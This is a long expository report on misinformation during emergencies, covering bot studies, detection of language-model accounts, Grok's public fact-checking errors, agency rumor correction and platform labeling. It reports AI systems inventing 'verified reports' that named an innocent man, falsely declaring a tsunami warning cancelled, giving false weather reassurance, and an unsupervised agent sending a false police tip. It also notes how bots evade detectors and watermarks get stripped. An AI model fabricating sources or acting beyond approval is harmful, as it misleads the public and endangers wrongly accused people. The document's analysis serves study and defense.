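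One of the four was the Parkland school shooting. Kitzie, Karami and Mohammadi (2018), in *Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND*, checked 117,261 accounts that had tweeted about it using Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks. It classified 5 percent as bots. The researchers then examined 408 of these bots that other users had retweeted. About 92.9 percent of the accounts retweeting them appeared to be human. About 59 percent of the retweets were of posts designed to provoke anger or another strong emotion, 11 percent shared facts about the shooting, and 4 percent spread conspiracy theories.

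Kitzie and colleagues began collecting tweets two days after the shooting, so their results cover the political argument that followed rather than the hours when police were looking for the gunman. They also discarded 92 retweeted accounts that had been labeled as bots because Twitter had verified them, and 51 because Botometer had classified them inconsistently.

After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, the Anti-Defamation League examined accounts that shared links to three false stories. It judged 11.6 percent of the accounts more likely than not to be automated. These posted 11.8 percent of the links, so they were about as active as the other accounts, and removing them all would have left nearly nine-tenths of the links.

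The Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 show how easily claims about bots can go beyond the evidence. In January 2020, two researchers reported that bots and trolls were promoting the hashtag #ArsonEmergency, which people used to blame the fires on arson, and the story received wide coverage. Weber, Falzon and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires*, then tested 2,512 accounts that had used the term. Botometer scored 20 as bots, 66 as uncertain and 2,426 as human. The 20 had posted 113 of the collected tweets, compared with 14,587 from the accounts scored as human.

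The first report could still be right, because the two teams used different detectors and only 812 tweets appeared in both collections. Twitter may also have deleted some automated accounts before the second team searched. But Weber and colleagues' most bot-like accounts could have belonged to "highly motivated people." One averaged 322 tweets a day. Another account, on the arson side, sent an opponent 26 nearly identical tweets in nine minutes, which an angry person could do by pasting.

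| Event | Accounts checked | Share that looked automated |
|---|---|---|
| Four US mass shootings, 2017–2018 | Everyone in the collection | Under 1% |
| Parkland alone, from two days afterwards | A random sample | 5% |
| Christchurch, 2019 | People who shared three false stories | 11.6% |
| Australian bushfires, 2019–2020 | Selected users of one hashtag | 0.8% |

The percentages are not comparable enough to show a trend, because the researchers tested different groups and used different tools or cutoffs. All the studies found that people did most of the posting, so a duty officer who assumed that a false story came from bots would usually have been wrong.

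### Why the old signs of automation have weakened

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes older detectors that were more than 98 percent accurate on traditional bots, but warns that accounts using language models are harder to tell from people. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) explains why, drawing on earlier work by the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara. Repeated phrases and awkward grammar came from the templates that operators used, and a cheap language model removes the need for templates.

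Researchers often measure repetition with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words two posts share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Gunman at the north entrance" and "shooter by the north door" make the same claim but share only two of eight words, so they score 0.25. The score can't be used to determine whether two witnesses wrote these posts or one person did with a chatbot.

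Cho and Yoon (2026) found in *Amplification to Synthesis* that the average similarity score within groups of similar posts fell from 0.99 around a presidential debate in 2016 to 0.27 around one in 2024. They consider this consistent with the use of generative AI, but the comparison is weak because the 2016 posts came from known Russian troll accounts, while the 2024 posts came from a general election collection that would include many ordinary people using their own words. Retweets also fell from 40 percent of the posts to 0.01 percent. The 2024 collection probably left most of them out, since people are unlikely to have stopped reposting.

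Timing has also become a weaker sign. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), an experimental detector for language-model accounts, still looks for rapid bursts of activity, although honest posts, like honest tips, also come in bursts. It also tests how far a compression program can shrink the record of an account's actions, since a repetitive record shrinks more. These checks will catch careless operators, but software can easily wait a random number of minutes and go quiet at night. Kitzie and colleagues warned as early as 2018 that bots which took breaks and varied their messages might escape Botometer.

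Some operators of automated accounts still post the same text repeatedly, which makes the accounts easier to detect. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied coordinated Chinese-language accounts active on Japanese-language X and found that just 30 texts made up 40 percent of their posts. Software can clear these repeated posts from a search page in seconds. As with filtered tips, staff should keep what it removes, because frightened people also copy calls for help and the software may remove those too.

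Connections between accounts may remain a useful clue for longer than the wording of their posts, because an operator can reword posts with a language model more easily than build a believable network of friends. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, known as fox8, that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it partly because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that these accounts followed one another closely and often amplified each other's posts, although individual accounts could look normal. But mapping such a network takes data and time that a duty officer rarely has, and members of a real neighborhood group also follow one another.

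The fox8 network shows that people have run such accounts on a real platform, but it doesn't show that the accounts have disrupted an emergency. Public evidence from emergencies is much thinner. The day after Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025, Utah's governor said that Russia and China had bots spreading disinformation and encouraging violence. As CBS News reported his remarks, he didn't say how many accounts there were or give evidence of how many used language models. He may have been right, but a monitoring team could not have used his statement to judge any particular post.

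### Chatbots that answer in public

A chatbot can mislead people without pretending to be a witness. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in a public reply. A wrong answer usually misleads someone who was trying to avoid spreading a rumor.

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from the service's first twelve weeks. They used another AI model to sort the requests by purpose, and two research assistants checked 500 of them. About 37 percent asked for information and 18 percent asked Grok to verify something. Grok typically answered in 2.68 minutes. The first helpful Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, typically took 21 hours to appear. X displays a note once users who usually disagree find it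 helpful.

People typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared, which makes the speed less useful. The typical reply was seen only 44 times, so most answers reached few people, though anyone can copy one into a post with a larger audience. Bobek and colleagues studied requests on every subject, and people may ask sooner in an emergency. They did not measure whether Grok's answers were right.

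*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 percent. Grok came close to the human level of agreement, but that level was low, and the fact-checkers weren't working minutes after an attack. In an experiment with 1,592 people, Renault and colleagues also found that the chatbots' answers changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

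That influence is harmful when the answer is wrong. In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an AI model correctly identified 90 percent of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make readers better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Readers were less likely to believe true headlines that the model wrongly labeled false. During a disaster, the same kind of error could lead people to doubt a real evacuation order.

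In July 2025, Grok gave false information about a tsunami warning in Hawaii. Authorities issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. and kept it active until after 10:30 p.m. That evening, Grok posted that they had canceled it at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe." Four minutes later, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) also describes reports of similar errors in Google's AI summaries. The waves did no major damage, so the mistake seems to have had no serious consequences, but nobody could have known that at the time.

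Chatbots have also named the wrong people. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified Kirk's killer before the authorities named Tyler Robinson. As false posts about the retired banker in Toronto spread, users asked Grok whether they were true. Its answer, which the AI Incident Database quotes, called him the alleged suspect "based on verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, but no such reports existed. The invented reports made the rumor seem confirmed, as the police scanner had done for the rumor about Sunil Tripathi. NDTV says that thousands of posts labeled the banker the culprit. Grok can't account for all of them, because people had begun accusing him before they asked it.

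Grok also altered pictures of the suspect, and other companies' tools made mistakes. Google's AI summary identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. An automated account run by the search company Perplexity described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario."

In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Grok described a verified video of a bystander disarming one of them as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It also attributed other footage of the attack to a cyclone, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. A detective collecting video from the public could discard real evidence because of such an answer.

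Chatbots get some breaking stories right. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, studied about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. One man posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and challenged people to check it with Grok, which called it "likely fabricated." When a rumor spread that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, the researchers examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently answered that it couldn't verify the claim.

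Grok gave 312 answers about a fake video of damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and they were inconsistent. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31 percent of the answers posted before the video received a Community Note wrongly confirmed that it showed damage at the airport. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in rejecting the video, so the improvement depended on people having already done the checking. Grok also accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings, partly because reliable outlets were reporting real strikes in the same city.

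An official chatbot isn't necessarily safer than an unofficial one. The Markup (2025) reports that a chatbot from Cal Fire, California's wildfire agency, could not tell users about evacuation orders and misstated how much of a fire crews had contained. If an agency cannot keep its chatbot current, the chatbot should answer questions about a fire only by directing people to the live evacuation map.

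Staff can use a chatbot to find a warning page or an earlier copy of a video, but they need to open whatever it cites and check the time, and often it cites nothing they can open. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026 and found that only 30.4 percent of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

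The results also suggest that staff shouldn't dismiss a post just because many people are asking whether it is true. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 percent true. Grok's verdicts are not an independent measure of accuracy, but a second AI system agreed with most of the verdicts in a sample.

### Counting sources instead of posts

After the Bondi attack, some social media posts, what looked like a news site and Grok misidentified the man who disarmed the gunman as "Edward Crabtree". His name was Ahmed al Ahmed. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the false name to an article on a website created on the day of the attack. Information Age describes the site as seemingly AI-generated and reports that Grok improved after users repeatedly corrected it, eventually tracing the false name to the same site. The mentions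 did not corroborate each other because they all came from one source with no firsthand knowledge of the attack.

A practical rule is to count independent first-hand sources and not treat the number of posts as evidence by itself. A first-hand source is a person who saw or heard part of the event, or a device, such as a camera or river gauge, that recorded it. Two sources are independent if neither got the information from the other or from the same third party. This fits the advice that a real mass shooting usually brings many 911 calls. Twenty calls count as twenty sources if the callers are in different parts of a building and each describes what they can see, but not if they are all calling about the same video.

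Here is how the 500 posts about the shopping center might break down, using invented numbers.

| What staff find | Posts | New first-hand sources |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's post that she heard bangs from the parking lot, and reposts of it | 320 | 1 |
| Reworded versions that use her photograph | 95 | 0 |
| Links to a local news page that quotes her | 48 | 0 |
| Chatbot answers that cite the news page, and screenshots of them | 22 | 0 |
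| Advertisements using the shopping center's hashtag | 14 | 0 |
| A shop worker's post that people are running past the north entrance | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **500** | **2** |

The two sources support different claims. One woman heard bangs and one worker saw people running, but nobody has reported seeing a gun. Somebody added the word "gunman" when rewording the first post. Two frightened witnesses are more than enough reason to send officers, but not to announce that there is a gunman.

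The volume of posts can be very misleading. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 10 percent before anyone reads the posts, or odds of 1 to 9, and a first-hand report like these is four times as likely if the attack is real. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If staff mistook ten copies of the first report for ten witnesses, they would multiply the odds by four ten times and arrive at more than 99.99 percent, although they had learned nothing after the first post.

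Staff don't have time to read every post, since 500 posts at a minute each would take more than eight hours. They can start with the most shared post, trace it to its earliest version, and set aside everything that uses the same picture, link or quotation. Then they can search the rest for people describing where they are. The shop worker's post, the one they most need to find, may have no reposts, so sorting by popularity would hide it.

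When two posts describe the same event, someone should contact both witnesses. One person can run two accounts and use a language model to give each a different voice, so posts that look independent may come from the same person. Honest witnesses can also make the same mistake, such as taking fireworks for gunshots. A guard watching the scene on security cameras would be a better third source than many more posts.

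If staff trace the posts and find no first-hand source, the report may still be true, since people hiding in a stockroom may not be posting. Staff should record that they found many posts but no witness, and ask the shopping center's security office what it can see.

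## Correcting false claims while the event is under way

After staff trace 500 posts to two frightened witnesses, the agency's spokesperson has to decide whether to tell the public. In many places, nobody is assigned that job until the disaster starts. When Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina in September 2024, Rutherford County's emergency manager asked Kerry Giles, the public transit director, to answer phones, handle the media and send information to residents. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) reports that a fallen tree had hit her house and others had trapped her inside. Within hours, 911 operators received more than 500 missing persons requests. Someone in her position needs a procedure simple enough to follow in those conditions.

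### Whether to answer

Brookings' *Fighting hurricane misinformation requires aggressive pushback* reports that people viewed false claims about that fall's hurricanes more than 160 million times within days. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, is less worried by viral posts. "Your average conspiracy theory dies on the vine," he says in Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026). Both may be right, since people can view a claim without believing it, and a few rumors can do most of the harm.

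The urgency of correcting a false claim depends more on how people might act on it than on how many have seen it. Deanne Criswell, then head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), worried that frightened survivors "won't apply for assistance," according to Idaho Capital Sun's *FEMA combats rumors and disinformation about disaster efforts* (2024). A rumor that officials are blocking an evacuation route is more urgent, because people who believe it may stay in the path of the storm.

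A spokesperson may also worry that a denial will spread the rumor. In an invented example, a correction reaches half of a town of 100,000 people, including half of those who have heard the rumor and half of those who haven't. One in ten people who heard the rumor believes it, and the correction persuades half of the believers it reaches. One in 1,000 people who first hear of the rumor from the correction ends up believing the rumor.

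| Share of the town that has heard the rumor | Believers the correction persuades | New believers it creates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10 | 50 |
| 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 20% | 500 | 40 |

Under these assumptions, the spokesperson should ignore a rumor that hardly anyone has heard. But the figures in the last column are probably too high. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some corrections backfired, making some conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested people who first heard a false claim from its correction. A week later, they were generally no more likely to hold the misconception than people who had heard neither the claim nor the correction.

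The people in these experiments were not deciding whether to leave their homes, so the results may not apply exactly to emergencies. Still, they suggest that correcting a dangerous false claim is usually worth the risk of spreading it. That risk is a stronger reason to stay silent when the claim names an innocent person, because even one new believer could threaten that person.

The spokesperson also needs to know which rumors are spreading, and Virtual Operations Support Teams can help. Lise Ann St. Denis, Amanda Hughes and Leysia Palen described an early team that helped a federal fire management team during the 2011 Shadow Lake Fire in Oregon. Germany's Federal Agency for Technical Relief has run its own team since 2016. Volunteers in places that still have electricity can search for posts, record each claim with a link and a time, and tell the agency which claims people are acting on.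 The agency should still decide what to say, since volunteers may not know what the crews have found.

Some agencies pay a company to do the monitoring. FEMA hired ZeroFox, a cybersecurity firm, to find threatening or otherwise problematic posts and ask platforms to remove them. Carrier Management (2025), drawing on agency records that Bloomberg News obtained, reports that FEMA later stopped the removal requests and ended the contract in April 2025. Much of ZeroFox's work concerned threats to staff, so it isn't clear how much this weakened FEMA's ability to notice ordinary rumors.

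### When to answer

The best evidence that a quick denial can work comes from two rumors studied at the University of Washington. During a hostage crisis in Sydney in December 2014, a radio host reported that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. The officers were actually on a scheduled tour of a mosque. Nearly all the tweets affirming the rumor appeared in the first 80 minutes, and most came from five widely retweeted accounts.

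Then the Australian Federal Police posted a single denial. Tweets about the rumor rose to one a second, all denials and 90 percent of them retweets of the police. The University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016) reports that tweets affirming the rumor never returned in significant numbers. Of 1,279 tweets, 38 percent affirmed the rumor and 57 percent denied it, or about two false tweets for every three denials. In the three Boston rumors that Starbird and colleagues first studied, false tweets outnumbered corrections by at least five to one.

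The other rumor began on a Saturday afternoon in January 2015, when flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet plane bound for Mexico. No communications staff were on duty, but an employee noticed the rumor from home about 20 minutes later. The airline was almost certain the code was an error but could not contact the plane during its final descent. It posted a denial anyway and confirmed it five minutes later. The rumor, which drew more than 27,000 tweets, then faded quickly.

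These are only two cases, and neither shows what would have happened without the denials. The WestJet rumor might have ended anyway once the plane landed safely. The Sydney case is more convincing because the tweets changed abruptly after the police posted. But retweets don't measure belief, and X now ranks posts differently than Twitter did then.

WestJet's decision turned out well, but an agency that denies something true may lose the public's trust for the rest of the emergency. An agency that is almost sure can say so: "We believe this signal is an error. The plane is landing, and we will confirm within ten minutes." This is nearly as quick as a flat denial and would still be accurate if the hijacking were real.

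Getting a correction approved often takes longer than writing it. Starbird argues that whoever runs the account needs the power to act, because a 20-minute wait can change the crisis. After the hijacking rumor, WestJet wrote more template messages that staff could post without a manager's approval. An emergency agency can do the same if the person posting confirms the facts with someone at the scene. FEMA announced its Helene rumor page on October 4, 2024 (FEMA, 2024), eight days after the storm made landfall, although staff had faced rumors almost immediately.

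### Which channel to use

The agency should respond to a rumor where people are seeing it. NPR recounts that FEMA staff in the 1990s spent all day watching television and listening to the radio for false reports. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, FEMA set up social media accounts for particular regions and languages.

False claims in private messages are harder to correct because the agency can't see most of them. During Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, a Jamaican minister said that many of the videos in her WhatsApp groups were fake, according to PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025). An agency can reach such groups with a short message that members can forward. The message needs the date, the time and a web address where people can check it, because someone could also forge a correction. Where a storm has knocked out phones, as Helene did, the agency needs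 local radio and notices at places that hand out supplies.

Officials often tell people to ignore social media and rely on official sources. *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (Duggins, 2026) reports that the head of emergency management in Mobile County, Alabama, recommended the National Weather Service before Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026. This is good advice, but local officials can make mistakes with AI too. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes an Alabama county emergency manager who used a chatbot to make an inaccurate graphic of where Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds. A meteorologist should check such a graphic before an agency publishes it.

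Many people will ask a chatbot about a warning. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases with real Weather Service alerts. With plain instructions and no access to the alerts, it gave false reassurance in 26 cases, or 37.7 percent. It never explicitly denied that an alert existed, but it implied that conditions were calm. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not reduce false reassurance, which occurred in 31 cases.

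With access to the alerts, it gave none. But under the plain instructions it also raised an alarm in 28 of 32 cases with no alert, while a version with more careful instructions raised none. One person labeled the answers, and another assistant might behave differently. Even so, agencies should publish warnings and cancellations in a format that software can read, with start and end times, because a chatbot may never find a correction that exists only as a picture on Facebook.

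No channel should depend on one person. FEMA's spokesperson, Jaclyn Rothenberg, stopped tweeting and giving interviews for her safety after people published personal information about her during the 2024 hurricanes. Several people should be able to post from an agency's account, and the posts don't need to carry their names.

### What FEMA's rumor page said

Most answers on *Hurricane Rumor Response*, FEMA's page for Helene and Milton, begin with "This is false," then explain why and often tell readers what to do. As Milton approached Florida, people claimed that FEMA was blocking residents from evacuating. The October 2024 version of *Hurricane Rumor Response* explained that FEMA doesn't control traffic, called the rumor dangerous, and told people under evacuation orders to leave immediately. Even a reader who still distrusted FEMA would know what local officials wanted them to do.

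The page also answered claims that FEMA was running internment camps. It explained that the agency had built temporary lodging for its workers, so that they didn't take hotel rooms from survivors, and that the sites normally had guards. A bare denial would have left people wondering about the guarded buildings they had seen.

A 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert shows why such explanations help. People read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, but they did so less often when the correction offered another cause, such as arson. The police in Sydney could likewise have mentioned the mosque tour.

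Opening with "This is false" works less well when part of the rumor is true. One FEMA answer began that way, said the agency had continued to support communities hit by Helene, and then explained that it had stopped sending teams door to door because of a threat to staff in North Carolina. The teams met survivors at fixed locations instead. In an email to other officials, Criswell wrote that survivor assistance, housing inspection and search and rescue teams had all "stood down following the initial reports." The support may well have continued in other forms, but a resident whose inspector had not come would have had good reason to distrust an answer that opened with a flat denial. Opening with what had changed would have been better.

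The North Carolina Department of Public Safety handled a similar problem better in *Ground Truth*. It confirmed that the state had used morgue trailers, explained that they supported local capacity, and linked to a fact-check of the claim that Helene's official death toll left out more than 100 bodies. To answer a rumor about people living in tents, it cited Haywood County and told readers that the county's responders had checked the reported addresses.

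Nobody seems to have established how much FEMA's page changes what people believe. Frank Cilluffo of Auburn University called an earlier version a positive step but said its effectiveness was hard to judge, according to KCUR (2018). The people who distrust FEMA most are probably the least likely to visit its website, so visitor numbers wouldn't show how well the page works.

A standing rumor-response page is still useful because the same rumors return. Campus Safety's *FEMA Reactivates Online Rumor Response Page to Combat Los Angeles Fire Misinformation* (2025) lists rumors that FEMA would take people's land, hand out vouchers and pay $3,000 a week for cleanup. FEMA had already answered versions of the first two after the 2024 hurricanes, so an agency can prepare answers to common rumors before the next disaster.

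FEMA's standing page, *Common Disaster-Related Rumors*, was still online in July 2025, and North Carolina's was still up in January 2026. FEMA was still answering rumors on social media in late 2026. Before a national alert test on November 17, people claimed the government was preparing for a catastrophe. FEMA joked on Facebook that it enjoyed a good fan theory but said "there is no secret emergency happening here," Raw Story reports. A joke is reasonable when nobody is in immediate danger, but it would be a poor answer to a rumor about an evacuation.

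Fact-checkers outside government do similar work. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) warned readers about viral videos showing fake severe weather alerts for individual states. Prebunking means warning people about a kind of falsehood before they encounter it. This avoids the delay of corrections, but it can also make people suspicious of real alerts.

### When people stop believing real footage

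During Hurricane Melissa, millions of people watched an AI-generated video that seemed to show the storm's eye from a passenger plane. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced it to a TikTok post whose caption said it wasn't real. Storm hunters had also filmed real footage from inside the hurricane. Someone told only that "the video of Melissa's eye from a plane" was fake could easily have rejected the real footage too.

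The Independent's *Watch out* gave viewers a more useful reason to reject the fake. Hurricanes can reach 55,000 feet, while passenger jets fly no higher than 43,000, so no passenger could have filmed that view. This doesn't rule out footage from the research planes of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA confirmed that the viral video was fake and published its own footage. An agency that publishes real footage should state the aircraft, date and time so that reporters can check it.

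In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, Beaty (2025) worries that people who know about fakes may hesitate when they receive a genuine warning. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes, or realistic synthetic videos, made them more likely to think real political videos were fake and did not help them recognize fake ones.

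In a hypothetical example, people see 900 real alerts and 100 fake ones. They believe 80 percent of the real alerts and 50 percent of the fakes, so they make 230 mistakes by rejecting 180 real alerts and believing 50 fakes. After an agency issues a general warning about AI, belief in both falls by 15 percentage points. People now reject 315 real alerts and believe 35 fakes, for a total of 350 mistakes. The agency could truthfully report that fewer people believed fakes, even though its warning had increased the total number of mistakes.

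The experiments used political videos, and nobody had to decide whether to evacuate, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an emergency. But they are a good reason not to just tell people to distrust what they see. "Check any alert at weather.gov" is better advice because it helps people confirm a real warning as well as reject a fake one. The agency should also tell people to start leaving if they can see flames or rising water, whether or not the website loads.

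### What police can't say

Correcting a rumor is harder in a criminal case because the police may know the truth but have good reasons not to publish it. For example, they may hold back a detail to test witnesses and confessions. If the killer used a hammer and the police deny rumors about a gun and then a knife, people will notice when they refuse to comment on a hammer. The police should therefore decline to discuss the weapon at all, unless the public needs to know about it to stay safe.

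Police can still deny that a fake document or recording came from them without revealing anything about the evidence. The statement "This is not a police report" is true even if the forger correctly guessed a detail such as the weapon, and reporters can publish it.

Fair trial rules also limit what police can say. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, bar lawyers in a case from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. They also require prosecutors to take reasonable care to prevent police who are assisting them from making such statements. Lawyers can still warn of danger and ask the public for evidence. If police said "the man in custody has confessed, so stop blaming his neighbor," they would clear the neighbor but might prejudice the trial. They could instead say "the neighbor is not a suspect," which clears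 the neighbor without mentioning a confession.

In England, contempt law restricts what anyone can publish once the police have made an arrest. On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Social media users spread a false name for him and claimed he was an asylum seeker. Police did not name him but said he was born in Cardiff, and the next day they said the name online was wrong. People still rioted outside a mosque in Southport that evening. On August 1, a judge allowed the media to name him, partly because of the misinformation, but riots continued elsewhere for days.

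The riots show that an accurate denial may do little when people are already angry and the police can't supply the true name, though more people might have rioted without the police's correction. When a driver hit a crowd in Liverpool in May 2025, the same force said within hours that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. In August 2025, national guidance encouraged forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases. Releasing these details can stop a false rumor, but it may also lead people to suspect the worst whenever police don't release them.

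Wrongly accused people also have a right to privacy. Police can clear someone without publishing where he was at the time or who was with him.

### A sample correction

Here is what police might post about the shopping center after checking a viral video of a gunman. The details are invented.

> **Riverside shopping center, update 1, 2:20 p.m.**
>
> The video of a gunman in a food court is not from Riverside. Our officers are in Riverside's food court, and it is not the one in the video. We know that one person heard loud bangs near the parking lot at about 2:05 p.m., and another saw people running past the north entrance. Officers are searching the building. We do not yet know what caused the bangs or whether anyone is hurt. We have not ruled out a gunman. Stay away from the north entrance and follow officers' directions. If you see someone who is armed or injured, call 911 when it is safe.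 We will post here again at 2:40 p.m., even if we have nothing new.

The first line disputes only the video, because the police would be guessing if they said there was no gunman. The message also explains how the police know the video is from somewhere else. The time at the top shows anyone who receives a forwarded copy how old the message is.

The police need to post at 2:40 as promised, or people will look for news elsewhere. If officers find that the bangs came from fireworks, the police should say so as prominently as they announced the search. Beaty similarly recommends communicating an "all clear" as deliberately as the original warning.

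## What platforms, AI developers and lawmakers can do

Police can correct a false video, but they can't label, slow down or delete the copies that keep circulating. Platforms can do all three, AI developers can refuse to make some fakes, and lawmakers can require action or punish hoaxers. Acting early keeps a fake from reaching many people, but the earlier a company acts, the less it knows about how someone will use the picture. When a user asks an AI company's software for a picture of a wolf at a city intersection, the company can't tell whether the user is illustrating a story or about to misdirect a search.

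### Refusing to draw or name a suspect

AI companies' rules mostly forbid deceit. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy on generative AI bars impersonating a person to deceive. Neither rule clearly covers someone who uploads a blurred police picture hoping to help, as some people in Fort Smith apparently did.

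In practice, AI tools have often generated faces when asked. ChatGPT and Gemini both drew faces for masked senators at Cooper and Farid's request, and Grok produced new faces for the agent in Minneapolis and the suspect in the Kirk shooting. Developers can impose restrictions under enough pressure. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and its AI company, xAI, had made sexualized deepfakes without people's valid consent, according to Wu and colleagues. The companies described new safeguards and agreed to annual outside audits, but the commissioner reserved judgment on whether the safeguards worked.

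Under a narrow restriction on suspects' faces, a chatbot could still brighten or crop a picture from a police appeal but would refuse to add features that the camera didn't record. The restriction would miss some appeals, and it might annoy people restoring old family photographs. It also couldn't stop anyone from using a model they can download and run on their own computer, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1. But people who "enhance" a suspect's picture to help probably use whichever chatbot is at hand, so refusals by the most popular ones could prevent many of these fakes.

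A chatbot could name a suspect only when it can link to a police or court statement naming that person. Grok's invented "verified reports" about the retired banker in Toronto would not have met this requirement. The chatbot would sometimes have to withhold a name that reliable newspapers had already published, but a delay of a few hours seems a minor drawback.

Developers can also make fakes easier to trace. OpenAI and Google add provenance marks to images their AI models generate, and xAI has introduced an identifier that helps it trace abusive requests sent through other companies' software. These measures may help police find a hoaxer later, but they don't stop the hoax. Researchers have also shown that an attack called MarkNull can strip watermarks.

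### Limiting what AI agents can submit

When OpenAI released its first browsing agent in January 2025, it said the agent would ask for approval before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. This safeguard depends on someone being there to approve. Nobody was watching the process that sent the false tip to Philadelphia. Anthropic responded to that incident by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

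Developers could block agents from submitting anything to police or emergency services unless a person has approved the exact text. A list of government web addresses would not be enough to identify every site that takes these submissions, since PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com looks like an ordinary commercial address. A complete ban on submissions by agents would go too far, because a blind witness may rely on an agent to fill in a form.

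Public bodies that want to accept reports from software could screen and limit them as X's Community Notes does. AI systems have been able to propose notes there since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that each system must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. A system with a net success rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 later published a note for people to rate.

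A police department could require companies whose software sends many tips to register, then accept fewer tips from any company whose tips contain no useful information. It couldn't require a witness to pass a test before giving a tip.

### Labels on posts

Platforms ask users to disclose realistic AI content and also add labels automatically. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. In September they tested the automatic labels by uploading pictures and videos that ten AI tools had generated of a person walking down a street.

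| Platform | What users must label | Test uploads that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not still pictures | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | AI-made or heavily edited content showing realistic scenes or people | 10 of 17 |
| X | No general requirement | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 |

The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent, although 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could read. TikTok and YouTube missed every OpenAI file, even though both companies say they check for the kind of signed metadata those files contained. In an earlier 2026 test, the news outlet Indicator found that Instagram labeled only 14 percent of its uploads, so detection seems to be improving. But the September test was easy because nobody had cropped or edited the files. The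 platforms also stripped most of the metadata from downloadable copies, which makes a fake harder to recognize when someone posts it elsewhere.

Platforms labeled a smaller share of the fakes already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for recent posts with words such as "flood" and "war," and closely examined a sample of 400. Of the 43 realistic fakes they found, 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. With so few fakes, the true share could be from about 20 to 48 percent. The realistic fakes in their wider sample, which also included searches for AI content, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

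Users may miss even a correct label. About 40 percent of the labels on Instagram appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

In May 2026, YouTube began labeling videos that its detection system identifies as synthetic. Creators can remove these labels, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as provenance marks. A witness can therefore remove a false label from a genuine video, but a hoaxer can also remove a correct one.

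### Whether labels change what people believe or share

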